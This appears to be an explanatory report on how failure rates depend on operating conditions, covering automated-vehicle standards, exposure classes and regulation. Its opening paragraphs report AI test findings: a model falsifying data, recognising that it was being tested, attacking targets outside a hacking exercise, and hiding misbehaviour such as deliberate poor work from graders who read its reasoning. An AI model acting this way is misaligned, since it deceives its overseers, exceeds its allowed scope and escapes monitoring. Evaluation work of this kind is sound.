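Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because the model recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days to run them, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

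The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The rate in real use would therefore depend heavily on how often people spell out the limits. It might also be lower than in either test, because the model often reasoned that the environment might be simulated. The institute does not yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

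The graders may also miss more of GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour, because they rely partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models. If the graders caught 90 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's, both models would have had about 81 actual cases. A drop that large is unlikely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually detect without the reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

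## What standards require to be stated about operating conditions

A failure rate can be statistically sound without specifying the conditions it applies to. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric*, give the example of a self-driving car that completes one mile through the evening crowds near Times Square without a collision. The usual formula gives a 90 per cent confidence bound of 0.9 deaths per mile, and it would give the same bound if the car drove that mile at 3 a.m. on empty streets. They argue that a safety metric should show where a vehicle is safe as well as how safe it is there.

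*IEC 61508* requires test data to have the same distribution as the demands in operation. Documents on automated driving mostly require manufacturers to state the limits of operation, but few require them to estimate how often each operating condition occurs.

### How an ODD is specified

The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from SAE International's standard J3016. The definition covers road and traffic features that must be present or absent, and limits such as weather and time of day. ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives engineers a structured way to describe these conditions. It groups them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). For each condition, the engineer states what the system can handle, such as rain up to a certain intensity.

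Neither document requires stating the share of driving in each condition. ISO 34503 includes traffic density, which describes how busy a road is at a given moment, not how often a fleet drives on busy roads.

A separate share for each condition would not be enough either, because conditions can depend on each other. If a quarter of the delivery van's trips are at night and a tenth are in rain, trips in rain at night make up 2.5 per cent of the total when rain is equally likely by day and by night, but 10 per cent when it all falls at night. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from a department of the University of Warwick for guidance on new United Nations rules, notes that such dependencies exist between the attributes of an ODD and between their values.

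### Exposure classes in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, requires engineers to state how often conditions occur, but only in broad classes. Engineers list the situations in which a fault could be dangerous and rate each combination of fault and situation for severity, controllability and exposure. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, controllability is how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm, and exposure is how often the situation occurs. Exposure has four main classes, plus a class, E0, for situations so unlikely that engineers can disregard them.

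| Class | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Very low (no figure) | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2 | Below 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3 | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | Above 10% | On almost every drive |

The share-of-time column applies when a fault is dangerous only if it happens during the situation, and the frequency column applies when the fault can lie unnoticed until the situation arises. Reversing, for example, may take up less than 1 per cent of driving time (E2) but happen on almost every drive (E4).

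The three ratings determine how rigorous development must be, on a scale from A to D. For a fault with the worst severity and controllability ratings, exposure ratings E1 to E4 give levels A, B, C and D. Suppose icy roads account for 0.5 per cent of driving time in one country and 5 per cent in another. The same fault in the same car would require level B in the first country and level C in the second. Engineers estimate exposure for the markets where they plan to sell the vehicle, and may not lower the estimate on the grounds that only a few vehicles will have the part.

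Exposure can vary as much between uses as between countries. Most drivers tow a trailer no more than a few times a year, but a builder may tow one every day. An exposure class based on most drivers would be two steps too low for the builder.

The classes are too broad for calculating an expected cost. Night rain stays in class E3 when it rises from 1 to 5 per cent of the van's trips, but the rise adds about 0.008 to the expected cost, which is more than the whole budget. The standard also warns against dividing situations too finely. Engineers who split "wet road" into ten kinds could put each kind in a lower exposure class, which would lower the required rigour without making anyone safer.

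### A pass mark that depends on exposure

Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed using exposure directly to decide whether a car passes. They worked on MUSICC, a British project that built a trial database of driving scenarios for use in vehicle approval. Some of their rules are absolute. If everyone else drives reasonably, for example, a single collision fails the car. Other outcomes, such as crashes that follow somebody else's bad driving, are acceptable if they are rare enough, and for these the method needs three inputs:

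- a tolerable rate $\lambda$ for each level of severity, per hour of use;
- an exposure $e$ for each general scenario, such as a cut-in, here in occurrences per hour;
- a probability $p(x)$ for each concrete case $x$ within the scenario, such as a cut-in at a particular speed and distance.

The highest acceptable share of cases with an outcome that severe is

$$l_{\text{acceptable}}=\frac{\lambda}{e}.$$

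The tester draws concrete cases from $p(x)$, runs them in simulation, and compares the share that fail with this limit. The next table shows the limit for a tolerable rate of one fatal crash in 10 million hours and the number of failure-free tests needed to demonstrate it with 95 per cent confidence.

| Occurrences per hour | Highest acceptable failure rate per case | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
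| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 30 million |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 300 million |

A car that has a fatal crash in 5 of every 100 million cut-ins would pass only where there are at most two cut-ins an hour, so it would pass in a town with one an hour but fail in a city with ten. If cut-ins in the city are also closer, $p(x)$ changes and the failure rate per cut-in rises. A claim based on this method would therefore have to state both the exposure and the distribution of cases. MUSICC was designed to store both alongside each scenario.

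Myers and Saigol also show that 10 million simulated cases may not settle whether a car meets a limit of one failure in 10 million. A car exactly at the limit would average one failure in that many cases and have a 37 per cent chance of none, so even a perfect result would not show that a car is good enough. They give a probability of 0.18 for two failures, but this is the chance of exactly two, and the test should use the chance of two or more, which is 0.26. By the same calculation, even three failures would not show that the car is too dangerous (0.08), while four would (0.02). With three or fewer failures, the decision depends on whether the regulator requires proof of safety or proof of danger.

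The tolerable rate applies to each scenario separately, so with 50 scenarios a car could pass all of them and still have 50 times the tolerable rate overall. Splitting cut-ins into equal numbers from the left and the right would halve the exposure of each and double its acceptable failure rate. A regulator would need either to fix the list of scenarios or to limit the total, $\sum_n e_n l_n$, where $e_n$ is the exposure to scenario $n$ and $l_n$ is the failure rate in it.

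Exposure figures cannot come from crash records alone, because those records reflect how dangerous a manoeuvre is as well as how common it is. In Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, turns at intersections account for 13.3 per cent of vehicles in fatal crashes and 27.3 per cent of those in other police-reported crashes. To measure exposure, Ali and colleagues searched recordings of 34.5 million miles of everyday driving and found more than 2.1 million turns, or about one every 16 miles. The recordings came from volunteers in six parts of the United States between 2010 and 2013. A robotaxi that circles city blocks would probably turn much more often.

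### Rules in Europe and the United States

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced detailed rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Union. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), changed several definitions to bring them closer to the UN rules, so the details below refer to the 2022 text.

Manufacturers set the limits of the ODD and state them in their application, along with their acceptance criteria, test results and the uncertainty of those results. The application form has no entry for how often each condition occurs. Some requirements don't need this information because they apply however rarely a condition occurs. For example, at speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view.

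Other requirements depend on the mix of driving. The regulation suggests an overall target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation for comparable services and situations, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. The same automated shuttle could meet the target on a route that mostly follows a separate busway and miss it on a route through busy streets.

The manufacturer also has to show that the vehicle does not increase risk, compared with manual driving, in each safety-relevant scenario. This requirement is much less sensitive to the mix. If $c_i$ is the automated vehicle's failure rate in scenario $i$ and $h_i$ the human one, then

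$$c_i\le h_i\ \text{for every } i\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_i p_i c_i\le\sum_i p_i h_i\ \text{for any shares } p_i.$$

A vehicle that meets this requirement is no worse than human drivers under any mix of those scenarios, as long as both face the same mix and the cases within each scenario stay the same. Its absolute failure rate can still rise above $10^{-7}$ if it moves to more dangerous roads. Checking the requirement also takes a reliable human failure rate for every scenario, which is hard to obtain for rare scenarios.

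The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, while the parallel Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can turn into national law. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), which describes the drafts a month before adoption, explains that manufacturers must argue in a "safety case" that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

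Checking coverage does not show whether the scenarios appear in realistic proportions. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This lets a manufacturer include an operational profile in its safety case, and an assessor ask for one. WMG also proposed safety case guidance that mentions new traffic densities, types of road user and behaviours. An assessor who followed it would look for some changes that can occur while the ODD limits stay the same.

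Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers authorise self-driving features for particular locations and circumstances. The safety principles they apply must aim for driving at least as safe as that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no numerical failure rate and does not require manufacturers to state the share of driving in each condition.

In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving systems, although its transport department had invited comments on the draft UN template in January. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, explain that the federal regulator acts mainly through recalls once vehicles are on the road. A recall usually concerns one dangerous behaviour, such as rolling through stop signs, rather than a vehicle's overall crash rate. Regulating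 through recalls makes the episode distribution less important to the regulator, but also means that nobody has to state one before launch.

### Leaving the ODD and monitoring in service

The EU's 2022 rules require a vehicle to recognise rain, snow, fog, light levels, time of day, road markings and road type, and to anticipate when it will leave its operational design domain. When it reaches the boundary, it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means slowing down and stopping in the safest possible place.

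The vehicle records each time it begins such a manoeuvre, the reason, and whether it reached a safe stop. The delivery van's operator could use these records to get the exit failure rate it needed, which had to stay below 3.6 per cent if rain always began during a trip. The manufacturer must report any failure to reach a necessary safe stop, and any driving outside the ODD, within a month if the problem needs a remedy. It must report safety-critical events, such as a crash that injures someone, without delay.

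Every year, the manufacturer also reports the totals per hour or per kilometre and must show that they are consistent with the safety assessed before launch. A single overall rate is not enough to show this. Suppose the van's failure rate doubled in every stratum while its trips returned from the deployment mix to the test mix. Its overall rate would still fall from 0.0132 to 0.0076, and the manufacturer would report a 42 per cent improvement.

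The required records only partly solve this problem. They include the time and position of each safety-related event, so an investigator can work out which failures happened at night or on a particular road. But they do not cover uneventful driving, and nobody can calculate failure rates without knowing the hours or kilometres driven in each stratum. Operators probably already have this information in their trip logs, so requiring them to report it would add little work.

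### Risk moved onto particular groups

An average does not show who gets hurt, even when it is based on the right mix of driving. Koopman and Widen give a deliberately extreme example in which automated cars halve road deaths, but all the victims are children getting on or off school buses. They argue that the public would reject such a system and that no vulnerable group should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls.

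Preventing this requires counting harm to each group separately. Separate budgets for day, night and night rain would not be enough, because risk can move from one group to another within each of those conditions. Suppose human drivers and two automated systems injure the following numbers of people over the same number of trips in the same conditions.

| Driver | Occupants injured | Pedestrians injured | Total |
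|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| System A | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| System B | 6 | 2 | 8 |

System A has the lowest total but doubles the number of injured pedestrians. If a regulator first excludes systems that increase the risk to any group and then chooses the lowest total, it will choose system B. The regulator would still need a total to tell whether system B was better than a third system that injured five occupants and two pedestrians.

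Koopman and Widen accept this and say that being safer than human drivers on average is "necessary but insufficient". They also want the human average weighted to match the conditions the automated vehicle drives in, as Chen and colleagues did for the streets where Waymo's cars drive.

They also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which a car's automatic emergency braking makes up for a computer driver that is worse than a person driving the same car. Their evidence for this is weaker. They cite Goodall for an 11 per cent higher crash rate with Tesla's automation on, but that figure appears to be his adjustment for drivers' ages, and his adjusted crash rate was still 10 per cent lower with Autopilot.

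Group limits are hard to enforce strictly because a group's risk can appear to rise by chance. If a regulator checked 20 groups separately, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a system that had not changed anyone's risk would have a 64 per cent chance of appearing worse for at least one group. It would be more practical to choose a few groups in advance, such as pedestrians, cyclists and road workers, and to investigate an apparent increase in risk before banning a vehicle.

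### Contents of a cost budget

None of these documents requires everything a reader would need to recalculate an expected cost for a different mix. A complete statement can combine the limits of an ODD, the exposures and case probabilities proposed by Myers and Saigol, and the event reports in the EU rules. It also needs the amount of driving in each stratum.

For the delivery van, the operator first has to decide whether the budget of 0.005 applies to the best estimate or to a confidence bound. If up to 30 per cent of trips can be on dry nights and up to 0.5 per cent in night rain, the worst permitted mix has an estimated cost of 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.0010. The approximate 95 per cent upper bound is 0.0064, which exceeds the budget. Limiting dry nights to 15 per cent lowers the estimate to 0.0033 and the upper bound to about 0.0043. The statement might then contain the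 following entries.

| Entry | Delivery van |
|---|---|
| Episode and cost | One trip, including any stop on leaving the ODD; the cost is 1 if the van commits any listed unsafe act |
| Budget | 0.005, as a 95% upper bound |
| Strata and shares | Dry night at most 15%, night rain at most 0.5%, the rest by day |
| Source of the shares | Last year's order times matched with local weather records |
| Cost per stratum | Day 0.001 (9 failures in 9,000 trips); dry night 0.01 (9 in 900); night rain 0.2 (20 in 100) |
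| Mix within strata | At most a fifth of night-rain trips in heavy rain |
| Untested conditions | Fog, which is outside the ODD; at most one trip in 2,000 may enter it by mistake |
| People harmed | Separate counts for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants |
| Re-estimation | After a change of software or city, or when a share exceeds its limit |

The fog entry is a worst case in which the van fails on every trip that enters fog. If one trip in 2,000 does so, this adds 0.0005 and brings the upper bound to about 0.0048. The source of the shares matters because order times from an existing human-driven service may not match demand for an automated one, particularly if the automated service is cheaper at night.

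The last entry needs a definite rule, since shares vary by chance. At the limit of 0.5 per cent, the operator would expect 10 night-rain trips in every 2,000. Sixteen or more would occur by chance only about 5 per cent of the time, so 16 could be the trigger. If the true share had doubled to 1 per cent, a batch of 2,000 trips would reach the trigger 84 per cent of the time. A yearly average would be a poor substitute, because a dry summer could offset a wet November in which the van was over its budget every week.

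If the trigger is a change in the shares alone, the operator can reweight the existing costs, provided that each stratum has enough data and its internal mix is unchanged. After a software update, the shares may still be right, but the existing costs were measured on the old policy, so the operator has to run new tests or show that the update could not have changed those costs.
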